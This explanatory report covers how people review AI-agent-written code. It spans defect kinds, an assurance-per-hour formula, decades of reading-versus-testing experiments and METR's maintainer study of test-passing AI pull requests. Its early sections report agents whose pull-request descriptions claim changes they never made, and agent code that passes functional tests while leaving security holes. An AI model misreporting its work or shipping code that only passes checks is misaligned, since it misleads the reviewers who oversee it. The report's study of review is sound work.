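# Human review of AI-written code: which checks give the most assurance per hour

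## What there is to check in AI-written code, and how assurance per hour is counted

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it takes effect. Teams have long combined review with testing because programmers make mistakes, which usually do more harm once people rely on the program. Agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little human input, now produce much of the code that needs review. A person asks an agent for a feature and gets back several hundred lines that no human has read. Someone then has to decide whether those lines should reach users, and has limited hours and several quite different ways to use them.

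### From the agent to the users

An agent works on its own copy of the program. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that needs approval before anyone merges it into the shared version. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a pull request as a series of commits (saved steps of work), the diff they add up to (the lines added, removed or altered), and metadata such as the title, description and author. GitHub, where many teams keep their code, puts these on separate tabs of one page, next to a tab with automated test results, and lists any approvals still missing.

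Reviewers tend to start with the description, and with agents that is a risk. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) sorted the cases in which an agent's description and its code disagreed. In 45.4% of these mismatches the description claimed a change that the agent had not made. (That is a share of the mismatches, not of all pull requests.)

Next, fixed programs automatically check every change and accept or reject it. A type checker rejects code that uses text where it needs a number. A test suite runs parts of the program and compares the results with its assertions, which are lines that state what must be true and fail if it is not. Then a person approves the change. Under the rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked GitHub's agent for the change does not count,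 so somebody else has to look at it. After the merge, the new code goes out to users, often in stages. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers at Meta releasing code gradually, watching the logs and rolling back when something breaks. A defect that passes every check and reaches users is called an escaped defect.

A person can check AI-written code in four ways. Code reading means examining the source code without running it. Test review means judging whether the tests check for the right behaviour. QA (quality assurance) through use means running the software and watching what it does. The fourth way is to build automatic checks, which also run on every later change. An AI reviewer, a model that examines a change and comments on it or blocks it, can take over some of the reading, but people still have to spend time judging its comments.

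The choice of checks matters more now because agents produce changes faster than people can read them. Osmani (2026) notes in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. At Meta, lines per diff have roughly doubled in a year, while the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours has fallen. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and estimated that AI tools raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%, a gap they attributed to human bottlenecks. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45% of engineers in a survey sponsored by a vendor of AI reviewers named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

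### Kinds of defect

A defect is a fault that makes software behave wrongly or insecurely. Pereira and colleagues sort defects into eight categories, but 82.8% of the defects in their verified set are "structural", so the categories are little help in deciding how to spend review time. Sorting defects by what a person would have to do to notice them is more useful for that purpose.

A wrong calculation is in the lines themselves, typically as a bad comparison or an arithmetic slip. Missing behaviour is harder to see, because the diff has no code for the case that the program should handle. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months. Incomplete handling of inputs made up 18% of the fixes, and local errors such as wrong arithmetic 10%. When the researchers had agents search the projects for bugs, incomplete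 handling made up 8% of what they found and local errors 19%, so the agents, at least, were better at spotting a wrong line than a missing one.

A broken connection occurs when two parts each work alone, but one never calls the other or calls it with the wrong input. A reviewer won't find it by reading either part by itself.

A security hole lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and ordinary use does not reveal it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined cases where agents' code passed its functional checks but failed the security purpose of the task. Some agents recognised the security requirement but built only part of the defence. In one recurring pattern, the hole was easy to overlook because the surrounding login logic was correct.

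When an agent misunderstands a requirement, the code does what the agent intended, but the intention was wrong. To find the error, a reviewer has to compare the code with the specification, a statement in prose or a formal language of what the software should do. If nobody wrote one, the reviewer has to ask the person who wanted the change.

The last item on the list is the maintainability issue, a flaw that makes code harder to understand or change but leaves its current behaviour correct. It is not strictly a defect, but it belongs here because reviewers spend time on it and it can cause defects later.

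The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp, and the count of defects is also inexact. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) note in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that programmers identify a fault by the change that repairs it, and that countless different changes could repair the same failure. Two teams debugging the same program may well list different defects.

### A constructed example

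Suppose a company rents out holiday cottages through a booking system and asks an agent to add refunds. A customer who cancels at least 14 days before arrival should get the money back, along with a confirmation email. The agent returns a 400-line change with a tidy description. Its tests try one cancellation thirty days ahead and another three days ahead, and both pass. The example is invented, as are its four flaws:

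- The refund deadline is one day off. The code requires more than 14 days where the rule says at least 14, so a customer who cancels exactly 14 days ahead gets nothing. This is a wrong calculation.
- A permission check is missing. The server refunds whichever booking number it receives, without checking that the booking belongs to the person logged in. Any customer could cancel a stranger's holiday, or hundreds of them. This is a security hole.
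- The confirmation email never goes out. The agent wrote a routine that composes and sends it, and the description mentions the email, but nothing in the program calls the routine. This is a broken connection, although to the customer it looks like missing behaviour.
- One routine is a duplicate. The agent wrote its own currency conversion when the system already had one. The two agree today, and they will stop agreeing when somebody corrects only one of them. This is a maintainability issue.

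The first flaw would be a misunderstood requirement if the company counted the 14 days from the check-in hour and the agent took them to be calendar days. Every line could then look right, but the deadline would still be wrong.

### Assurance per hour

Assurance per hour is the expected harm from defects that a check removes, divided by the human hours it takes:

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_i n_i \, c_i \, p_i(t)$$

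The sum runs over the kinds of defect. For each kind $i$, $n_i$ is the expected number in the change before anyone checks it, $c_i$ is the cost if one escapes, and $p_i(t)$ is the chance that $t$ hours of this check will find it. The formula assumes that somebody repairs each defect found without adding a new one. For a maintainability issue, $c_i$ is the cost of the later work and later defects it causes. The factor $p_i(t)$ comes from older work on the economics of testing. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) uses a "difficulty function", the probability that a given technique, applied with a given effort, misses a given fault. $p_i(t)$ is one minus that probability.

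This example applies the formula to the refund change, using invented numbers. Reviewers do not know which flaws the change contains, only roughly how often changes of this sort contain each one. One reviewer spends an hour reading quickly through all 400 lines. Another spends the hour checking only who is allowed to do what.

| Flaw | Expected number | Cost if it escapes | Quick read: chance of finding it | Quick read: harm removed | Access-rights hour: chance of finding it | Access-rights hour: harm removed |
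|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | 0.3 | $2,000 | 20% | $120 | 0% | $0 |
| Missing permission check | 0.1 | $50,000 | 10% | $500 | 60% | $3,000 |
| Unsent email | 0.3 | $1,000 | 30% | $90 | 0% | $0 |
| Duplicated routine | 0.8 | $200 | 80% | $128 | 0% | $0 |
| Total | | | 0.80 flaws found | $838 | 0.06 flaws found | $3,000 |

The quick read finds about thirteen times as many flaws but removes a little over a quarter as much harm. The costs are invented, and different ones would reverse the result, so the table doesn't favour either practice. It does show that counting flaws and counting harm can give very different results.

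Most experiments nevertheless report defects found per hour, because experimenters can count defects but rarely know how much harm an escaped defect would have caused. They often plant defects, called seeded defects, and count how many of them reviewers find. This gives the detection rate, the share of the defects present that a check finds. Defects per hour ranks checks in the same order as assurance per hour if every defect would cause the same harm, but the harm varies enormously.

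Part of the variation comes from how often users run into a defect. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as much. Frankl and colleagues show mathematically that the testing method that finds the most failures can leave a program less reliable than one that finds fewer, if the failures it finds are trivial. Their measure leaves out the harm each failure does, which accounts for most of the difference between an unsent email and a stranger's cancelled holiday in the refund example.

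In a study of AI bug-finding by Paina and colleagues, judges confirmed that 85% of the bugs reported by agents were real. The researchers estimate that maintainers, at their current pace, would leave more than two thirds of those real bugs unfixed for at least ten years. That estimate is an extrapolation, and unfixed bugs can still do harm. Even so, a tool that reports a thousand valid bugs may remove much less risk than one would expect from that number.

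Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, regard seeded defects as a reasonable stand-in for real ones in small procedures, but as untrustworthy in complex software. Many failures in large, mature systems come from mismatches between modules, which are hard to imitate by altering a line or two. We could therefore learn something about the wrong deadline from an experiment with seeded one-line errors, but very little about the unsent email.

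Counting the hours takes as much care as counting the defects. Suppose each hour of reading finds half of the remaining defects. The first hour finds 50% of the defects and the second another 25%, an average of 37.5% per hour, while a third hour would add only 12.5%. A rate measured in a one-hour experiment therefore does not carry over to a whole day. Nobody has established the shape of this curve for most checks, and *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports that the data are not sufficient to settle it. The hours should also include time spent on false alarms and on building the check. An automatic check that takes four hours to write and then runs on 200 changes uses a little over a minute of human time per change.

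Assurance per hour leaves out some of the benefits of review. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, stresses that teams also use review to share knowledge of the code, spread ownership and teach junior engineers. A team that values these benefits should count them separately, because a check can score very well on assurance per hour without teaching anyone anything.

### What a clean result is worth

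Most of the time a check finds nothing, and the reviewer has to decide how much comfort to take from that. Say 30% of changes like this one contain a defect and the check finds half of all defects. Out of 100 changes, 30 are faulty. The check stops 15 of them and lets 85 changes through, of which 15 are still faulty. So a pass lowers the chance of a defect from 30% to 15/85, about 18%. In general, if $q$ is the chance of a defect beforehand and $d$ the detection rate, then

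$$P(\text{defect} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

provided the check never rejects a sound change. A check that finds 90% of defects would bring the 30% down to about 4%.

The starting chance $q$ matters as much as the quality of the check, but people easily forget it. In an example from Bertolino and Strigini, 200 of 10,000 programs are free of faults, and only 5% of the faulty ones pass the tests. The 200 fault-free programs pass, but so do 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones, so a program that passes is 29% likely to be fault-free (200/690), not 95%.

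For AI-written code, $q$ varies between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in popular projects had security smells (patterns that often signal a weakness) no more often than human ones. Agents differed much more from one another than from people, and the agent with the most smells also submitted far larger changes. Osmani cites a count by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, that found about 1.7 times as many issues of all sorts in pull requests with an AI co-author as in purely human ones. The two results measure different things and need not conflict. A reviewer should start from the particular agent's record on changes of similar size. If 80% of an agent's sprawling changes contain a defect, a change that passes a check that finds half of those defects still has a 67% chance of containing one.

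A single detection rate also doesn't show which defects a check can find. If the earlier 30% consists of a 20% chance of a wrong calculation and a 10% chance of a missing permission check, never both at once, then a review that finds three quarters of wrong calculations and no permission faults still finds half of all defects. Code that passes still has about an 18% chance of a defect, but two thirds of that is now the permission fault, the more serious one. The chance of a permission fault is now 0.10/0.85, or about 12%, slightly higher than the 10% before the review.

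## Experiments that compared reading code with testing it

To estimate assurance per hour, a team needs to know how likely each check is to find each kind of defect in a given time. The most direct way to measure this is to give people programs whose defects the experimenter knows, have them try different techniques, and count the defects they find. Researchers have done this repeatedly since the 1970s. People wrote all the code in the experiments described below, so the results are a baseline that reviewers of agents' work have to adjust.

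### How Basili and Selby set up their experiment

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared three techniques in three rounds. The first two rounds used students at the University of Maryland, 29 in 1982 and 13 in 1983. The last, in 1984, used 32 professionals from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation. They wrote ground software for satellites and averaged ten years of experience.

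The experiment used four programs: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a small library for handling lists, and a program that maintained a database of bibliographic references. They were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 defects in total. Many of the defects were the original programmers' mistakes, and the experimenters planted others. Each round used three programs, and the professionals never saw the plotting routine.

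Everyone used all three techniques, which kept a few very good programmers from skewing the comparison much. They used each one on a different program and a different day. The whole group worked on the same program on the same day, so nobody could warn the others about its defects.

Code reading followed a method called stepwise abstraction. The reader starts with the smallest pieces of code, writes down what each one does, and combines these notes into descriptions of larger pieces until they describe the whole program. The reader then compares that description with the specification. For the refund deadline in the cottage example, a reader would note that a line is true "if more than 14 days remain", then that the routine "refunds the price if more than 14 days remain", and would see the mismatch on finding "at least 14 days" in the specification.

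Functional testers worked from the specification and could run the program but not see its source. They divided the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and tested each group and the boundaries between groups. For the refund rule, they would try cancelling early, late, and exactly 14 days ahead.

Structural testers first worked from the source code alone, writing tests until every statement had run at least once. They then received the specification and checked the output they already had against it. For the refund rule, one test at thirty days and another at three days could run every statement without revealing that the deadline is one day off.

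### What each group found

The table gives the average number of defects per person and program, and the average per hour.

| Group | Measure | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 professionals | Defects found | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| | Defects per hour | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 29 students (1982) | Defects found | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| | Defects per hour | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
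| 13 students (1983) | Defects found | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| | Defects per hour | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the professionals read code, they found an estimated 1.24 more defects per program than when they tested it (95% interval 0.73 to 1.75), and 1.49 more per hour (0.75 to 2.23). Both figures compare reading with the average of the two kinds of testing. Compared with functional testing alone, reading found only about 0.6 more defects per program, but its lead per hour was the same. Among the students, the techniques did not differ significantly in defects found per hour in either round. The 1983 readers found about half as many defects per hour as the testers, but 13 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

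The professionals' lead per hour also needs careful interpretation. Individual results ran from 0 to 14 defects an hour, and the readers' standard deviation was as large as their average. Basili and Selby also found that the lead depended on the program, with readers especially fast on the list library. The published source code suggests a reason. Six of the library's seven defects seem to come from one confusion about a counter, which some routines treat as the number of items in the list and others as one more than that. A reader who notices the confusion can find several defects with little extra effort, but a tester has to find each one separately. If this inference from the code is right, a good part of the readers' speed came from one mistake in one program.

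The same problem affects the results by kind of defect. Basili and Selby's "interface" defects, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, closely resemble the broken connections in AI-written code. Over all three rounds, readers found 47% of them, functional testers 31% and structural testers 25%. But there were only 13 interface defects, including the six from the list library. Readers did worst on control defects, which send the program down the wrong path, finding 43%, while functional testers found 67% and structural testers 49%. Everyone did badly on the three data defects, which are mistakes in using a data structure, finding 21% to 28% of them.

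The results for missing code are probably the most useful for judging tests, since a test suite can run every line of a program without revealing that something was left out. Ten of the 34 defects were omissions, meaning code the programmer had forgotten to include. Functional testers found 61% of these and readers found 56%, but structural testers found only 39%, and 44% of the structural testers found none.

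### Visible defects that testers did not notice

The software that ran the programs recorded every input without the testers' knowledge, so Basili and Selby could work out which defects had shown up in each tester's output and compare them with the defects the tester reported.

On average, the tests ran 97% of the statements and made 68% of the defects visible. Testers reported 70.3% of the visible ones. So the tests did not expose about 32% of all the defects, and the testers overlooked another 20% and reported just under half. Test coverage did not correlate with the number of defects a tester found.

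Given a word of more than 30 characters, the text formatter printed an error message that misspelled "too long" as "to long". Another defect made it print the message once for every surplus character. Even so, about three quarters of the testers whose output contained the misspelling did not report it. Some may have seen it and thought it too trivial to write down, but testers also failed to report about a fifth of the visible control defects and nearly a fifth of the visible interface defects.

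In earlier experiments, too, people overlooked failures that their tests had revealed. Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, describe an experiment that Hetzel ran in the 1970s, in which 39 students and professionals noticed only about half of the failures their tests had revealed. In 1978 Myers gave 59 IBM developers a program of 63 statements with 15 defects. They also overlooked many revealed failures, and found about a third of the defects on average. The gap between failures revealed and failures noticed varies in size, but it appears across different people, programs and decades, which makes it one of the sturdier findings here. An assertion closes the gap for whatever it covers because the computer compares the actual result with the expected one, though somebody still has to write down the correct expected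 result.

Basili and Selby also asked the professionals to estimate what share of the defects they had found. The average estimate was 75%, but the actual share was 50%. Code readers judged themselves best, with a correlation of 0.79 between estimated and actual share, compared with 0.57 for structural testers and no correlation for functional testers. In *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (1997), Basili recalled that readers correctly thought they had found about half the defects, while functional testers wrongly thought they had found nearly all of them. More than 90% of the participants nevertheless believed that functional testing had worked best.

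This matters when a reviewer decides whether to stop. A reader who correctly senses that half the defects remain can ask for another hour, but a tester who wrongly feels finished will approve the change. One likely reason for the difference is that readers know which passages they didn't understand, while nothing alerts testers to the inputs they didn't think of.

### When readers expect testing to follow

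After the experiment, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory made code reading part of its normal process, but the number of defects hardly fell. Basili suspected that developers read carelessly because they expected testing to make up for their mistakes. In a further experiment, people who could not test afterwards read more effectively than people who knew they could, which supported his explanation.

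The laboratory then tried Cleanroom, in which developers do not run their own code before handing it to separate testers. In the first project, of about 40,000 lines, developers spent about half of their coding time reading, up from the usual 10%. The failure rate in testing fell by 25% and productivity rose by about 30%. Cleanroom also changed several other things, so the gains cannot all be attributed to reading. A later project of 160,000 lines did less well. Two developers read all the code in the first project, but both found the same defect in only 26% of cases. Basili thought this showed they were not applying stepwise abstraction well. It also means each reader caught many defects that the other missed.

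### Later experiments disagree

Basili and Selby thought their comparison was a little unfair to reading. A tester who sees a failure still has to find its cause in the source, while a reader has usually found it already. Kamsties and Lott tested this in 1995 by having students use similar techniques on C programs of about 270 lines, with an added step in which everyone had to trace each failure to the code responsible.

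Lott and Rombach report that the readers needed very little extra time to trace the causes of failures, as Basili and Selby had expected. The functional testers needed much longer for that step, but they found the failures so quickly that they were still the fastest overall. The techniques did not differ significantly in the share of failures found, and the students again found about half of the defects on average.

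The largest set of replications showed a clearer advantage for testing over reading. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues ran the experiment eight times at four universities in Spain and Uruguay, with about 450 students (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, 2012). Six of the runs included reading. Functional and structural testing each scored about 79%, and reading scored 47%.

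Those scores are not quite comparable, however, because testers got credit for producing a test that exposed a defect, even if they would not have noticed the result, while readers got credit only for defects they reported. If these students had noticed 70% of the visible defects, as Basili and Selby's testers did, the 79% would fall to about 56%, and the gap between testing and reading would be about 9 percentage points instead of 32. This correction is rough because the 70% comes from other people working on other programs, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the scoring.

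Several other experiments found no technique clearly better. Roper, Wood and Miller (1997), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, had 47 students apply the three techniques to small C programs and found them broadly similar. In another experiment, students read and tested concurrent Java programs that respond to events, under a two-hour limit, and the two techniques did not differ significantly. Among the more experienced students, though, testers found many defects that the experimenters had not planted and readers found none of those, an advantage that scoring only planted defects would have hidden.

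In 2003, Runeson and Andrews compared reading guided by usage scenarios with structural testing. The testers detected more defects, but the readers traced a larger share of the defects they found to the cause. The testers also took longer, so the two groups did not differ significantly in defects detected per hour. *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments* (Runeson, Stefik and Andrews, 2014) compares this result with two follow-ups. When the same researchers repeated the experiment with the same materials, the two techniques no longer differed in the number of defects found, but they did differ in the number found per hour. When another group switched to embedded software and adapted the techniques, the ranking of the two techniques reversed.

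Such disagreement is common in software engineering. Runeson, Stefik and Andrews cite a survey of 133 replications in which researchers fully confirmed the original result 82% of the time when they repeated their own experiments, but only 26% of the time when they repeated someone else's.

How well people were taught to read does not fully explain the conflicting results. Basili argues that reading did poorly in Hetzel's and Myers's experiments because participants had no defined technique. That fits Myers, whose teams used an ad hoc method. But by Lott and Rombach's account, Hetzel's readers described the smallest pieces of code first and then combined the descriptions, which is very close to stepwise abstraction, and they still did worse than the testers. Kamsties and Lott, Roper and colleagues, and Juristo and colleagues all used stepwise abstraction, and none found that readers clearly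 did better. Experience may also matter, since the participants in these later experiments were students, but nobody has repeated the comparison with enough professionals to tell.

The program and its defects seem to matter at least as much as the technique. In Hetzel's experiment, the programs made a larger difference than the techniques. Juristo and colleagues found reading only slightly worse than testing on a program that handled tree structures, but far worse on their other two programs. They examined the tree program and found nothing special about it. Defects of the same type, such as a missing condition, were also easy to find in one program and hard in another, so they concluded that their defect categories could not predict which technique would work. These experiments therefore give only weak guidance on matching checks to kinds of defect, and a team should treat a rule like "reading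 finds interface defects" as a guess to test on its own code.

The more dependable advice is to mix techniques. Roper and colleagues found that combinations were consistently much more effective than any single technique, and Runeson and Andrews found that readers and testers caught different defects. Runeson, Andersson and colleagues reviewed 12 studies in *What do we know about defect detection methods* (2006) and called the results somewhat inconclusive. They recommended reading for requirements and designs, and testing for code.

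### What a defect costs in hours

For *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques*, Stefan Wagner reviewed 68 papers and pooled results from many settings. Testing found a median of 1.5 defects per hour, and inspection, his general term for organised reading, found 1.18. Inspection had the higher average, 1.87 compared with 1.26 for testing, because a few inspections were very productive. Inspection rates ranged from 0.16 to 6 defects per hour, so a team cannot use the pooled figures to predict which method will be faster on its own code.

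Fixing a defect usually takes longer than finding it. Wagner's median repair times are about 2 hours for a defect found by code inspection, 2.5 hours for one found by a unit test (a test of one small part) and 6.2 hours for one found by a test of the whole system. Adding the time to find the defect gives totals of roughly 2.8, 3.2 and 6.9 hours. These sums combine medians from different studies, so only the broad pattern is reliable. Testing seems to take longer mainly because someone has to trace the failure back to its cause.

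Agents may reduce the time people spend tracing failures to their causes. If an agent can find and fix the cause from a tester's description of the failure, people mostly spend time noticing the failure and checking the repair. Reading would then lose much of the advantage that Basili and Selby claimed for it. The experiments don't measure this, since people did all the tracing.

Nearly all of these figures count defects without weighing the harm they cause. In Basili and Selby's database program, adding a record under a key already in use overwrote the existing record. The scoring counted this data-losing defect the same as the misspelled error message. Wagner (2004), in *Efficiency Analysis of Defect-Detection Techniques*, examined how much this matters on a three-year military software project in Germany. For testing, he compared the number of defects found per hour with the reduction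 in failure rate per hour of effort, and could not show a correlation between the two.

### From small programs to agents' changes

The absolute numbers of defects found per hour almost certainly do not carry over to AI-written code, though the ratio between techniques might. Basili and Selby's four programs had about four defects per 100 lines, so a 400-line change would contain about 16. If an agent's change of that size contains only one, an equally fast and thorough reader will find about 0.2 defects per hour, a sixteenth of the professionals' 3.3.

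Time is a problem too. The professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours on programs that averaged about 230 lines, or a little over 80 lines an hour. At that pace, the 400-line refund change would take nearly five hours. At Wagner's median for code inspection, about 11 staff-hours per 1,000 lines, it would take about four and a half. Someone who reviews the change in 30 minutes is working much faster than the professionals did, and will probably find a much smaller share of the defects.

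The mix of defects is likely to differ as well. Many of the experimental defects would show up in an obvious test, such as a list with one item. An agent that runs its own tests before opening a pull request should catch a fair number of these, leaving the reviewer with defects the agent did not test for. No one in these experiments started with tests that already passed, so the results cannot show what a second round of testing adds, or whether it helps to read an agent's tests before its code. Basili and Selby's testers also planned their inputs in advance, so their scores are a poor guide to exploratory testing, in which people decide what to try next as they use the software.

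Readers had the whole program and a full specification. This probably helped them find interface defects, because they could see the code on both sides of each interface. A diff leaves out the unchanged code, so a reader of the refund change would have to search the rest of the system to learn that nothing calls the email routine. Reviewers of an agent's work also often have no specification beyond the original request.

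The programs in Basili and Selby's experiment had almost no explanatory comments, which they called a worst case for readers. They expected helpful comments to improve reading and thought readers could ignore doubtful ones. Agents tend to supply plenty of comments and a tidy description, which should make their code quicker to follow. But a reader may accept the agent's account of a routine instead of working out what it does from the code, as stepwise abstraction requires. If the specification and the comment both give the limit as "at least 14 days" but the code checks for "more than 14", a reader who trusts the comment will miss the error.

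## Reading the code

A careful reviewer of an agent's pull request works out what the change is for, traces what the new code does, compares it with the rest of the system, and looks for what is missing. Checking that each line makes sense is not enough. In the cottage example, all 400 lines of the refund change could make sense individually, and the change would still have four flaws.

### From the request to the missing lines

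The original request is the best place to find the purpose of a change. The agent's description only records how the agent understood the request, and sometimes lists changes the agent never made. In the refund change, the reader learns the rule "at least 14 days" from the request before seeing any code. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied reviewers at Microsoft and found that understanding the change is the key part of the job (*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*). Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues name missing rationale and context as reviewers' main difficulty (*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, 2026).

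The reader traces the code by picking a concrete input and following it through the changed lines. Suppose a customer cancels exactly 14 days before arrival. The program calculates that 14 days remain, checks whether 14 is more than 14, and skips the refund. Someone who reads the condition without a number in mind can easily miss the error.

To compare the change with the rest of the system, the reader searches the whole program for the name of each new routine and finds that nothing calls the one that sends the confirmation email. The reader also searches for older code that does the same job as the new code, and finds the existing currency conversion. Each search takes a minute or two.

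To spot missing code, the reviewer needs a list of questions that don't come from the diff, such as who is allowed to do this, what happens if the payment company doesn't answer, and what happens if the customer presses the button twice. The reviewer then looks for the line that deals with each question. The refund change has no line that checks permission.

Of these steps, only tracing takes time roughly in proportion to the number of changed lines, although the usual advice about review speed is given in lines of code. Twenty lines of login code may need an hour of searching and questioning, while 400 lines of repetitive page layout may need ten minutes.

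### Where the 400-line limit comes from

Programmers often hear that nobody can usefully review more than about 400 lines of code at once. Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, repeats the figure as a limit on human concentration. It goes back to a study at Cisco that Smart Bear, a company that sells review software, finished in 2006 and summarized in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months, 50 developers working on a teleconferencing product used Smart Bear's tool to review every change before it went into the shared code, producing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines.

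The tool recorded the size of each change and the time reviewers spent on it. Smart Bear then calculated defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, and found that it fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. Density was also low when people read fast. The company concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum, that nobody should read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and that a session should last about an hour. It derived the hour partly by dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour, and also cited other research on concentration.

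Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* covers details from the full chapter that the summary leaves out. Smart Bear did not trust the defect records in its own database, so it picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. Reviewers had found no defects in 61% of them. A "defect" was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so renaming a variable counted as much as fixing a lost refund. The study had no control group. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so a low defect density could mean that reviewers missed many or that there were few to find.

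A more serious problem is that defects found per hour hardly depended on the size of the change, which alone could produce the falling curve. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour and spends an hour on every change will find 75 defects per 1,000 lines in a 200-line change and 15 in a 1,000-line change. Density drops to a fifth although the reviewer found defects at the same rate. So the curve may mostly show that people do not spend five times as long on a change that is five times as large. That matters, because they will miss more of the defects in the large change, but more review time is as much a remedy as smaller changes. Smart Bear's separate finding that reviewers did much worse after about an hour is a better argument for short sessions.

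Other evidence on size is thin. *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, the book in which Smart Bear published the study, notes that Michael Fagan's formal inspections at IBM in the 1970s covered at most 250 lines at a time. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that at Microsoft the share of useful comments fell noticeably only when a change reached about 20 files. Duerschmid, in *Modern Code Review*, supports the 400-line rule with a study of 212,687 pull requests in which 66% to 75% of the defects that reviewers detected were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. That figure depends on how much code arrived in pull requests of that size, so it can't show at what size reviewers get worse at finding defects.

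Planning for 300 to 400 lines an hour, in sessions of about an hour, seems reasonable. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, drawing on a 2010 book about software research, gives a useful limit of about 50 lines every ten minutes and a yield of roughly one defect in that time, or six an hour. Smart Bear told teams to expect 15 an hour. Both figures are well above the rate of the professionals at NASA, who read far more slowly. Much of the spread probably comes from what each study counted as a defect.

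### What reviewers write comments about

Most review comments are about clarity and upkeep. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 findings from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews, counting anything the review team agreed was a flaw. They found that 75% were maintainability issues that did not affect the software's visible behavior.

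That result fits earlier work. Mäntylä and Lassenius report that in the 130 inspection sessions Siy and Votta studied, 60% of findings were maintainability issues, 18% were faults that would make the system fail, and 22% were false alarms. Excluding false alarms, 77% of findings were maintainability issues. O'Neill reported that 85% of findings across more than 3,000 inspections did not affect execution, but described the methods only vaguely.

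Czerwonka and colleagues report that about 15% of review comments at Microsoft indicated a possible defect and at least 50% concerned maintainability. Bacchelli and Bird had earlier found that developers and managers there gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but that reviews were less about defects than people expected. According to Code Climate, a vendor of code analysis tools, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers and classified 570 comments.

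The title *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* claims more than the 15% figure supports. Entropic Thoughts objects that the share of comments about defects is not a detection rate, because reviewers may also write many other comments. If each review had four comments, each with an independent 15% chance of pointing to a defect, about 48% of reviews would flag at least one. For detection rates, Mäntylä and Lassenius quote an estimate that reviews catch 60% of defects, and Kamalı and colleagues cite Fagan's report of up to 80% before testing. Fagan's inspections had a trained moderator, checklists and a meeting, so a quick look at a pull request is unlikely to do as well.

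Maintainability comments can save work later. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe an experiment with two versions of a system that behaved identically but differed in structure. Adding a feature to the worse-structured version took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. People did that work, and the penalty may be smaller if an agent makes the next change. But a reviewer with one hour for a change to code that moves money can usually leave duplicated code until after the permission check.

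Who reads the code also matters. Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors judged only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer had not seen that part of the program before. By the reviewer's third review of the same part, the figure was 67%. When agents write most of a program, fewer people will know its code from having written it, so teams may gain a good deal by assigning the same reviewers to the same parts.

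### What reading finds after the tests pass

Automatic tests will already have checked most agents' changes before a person opens them, so the question is how many problems are left to find. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the most direct measurement of this. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes 500 real issues from open-source projects and runs automated tests on each solution. Four active maintainers of three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the issues. They said whether they would merge each one, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

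The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, compared with 35 points before it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The adjustment is rough, since a share measured on 47 changes can easily be off by 13 points either way.

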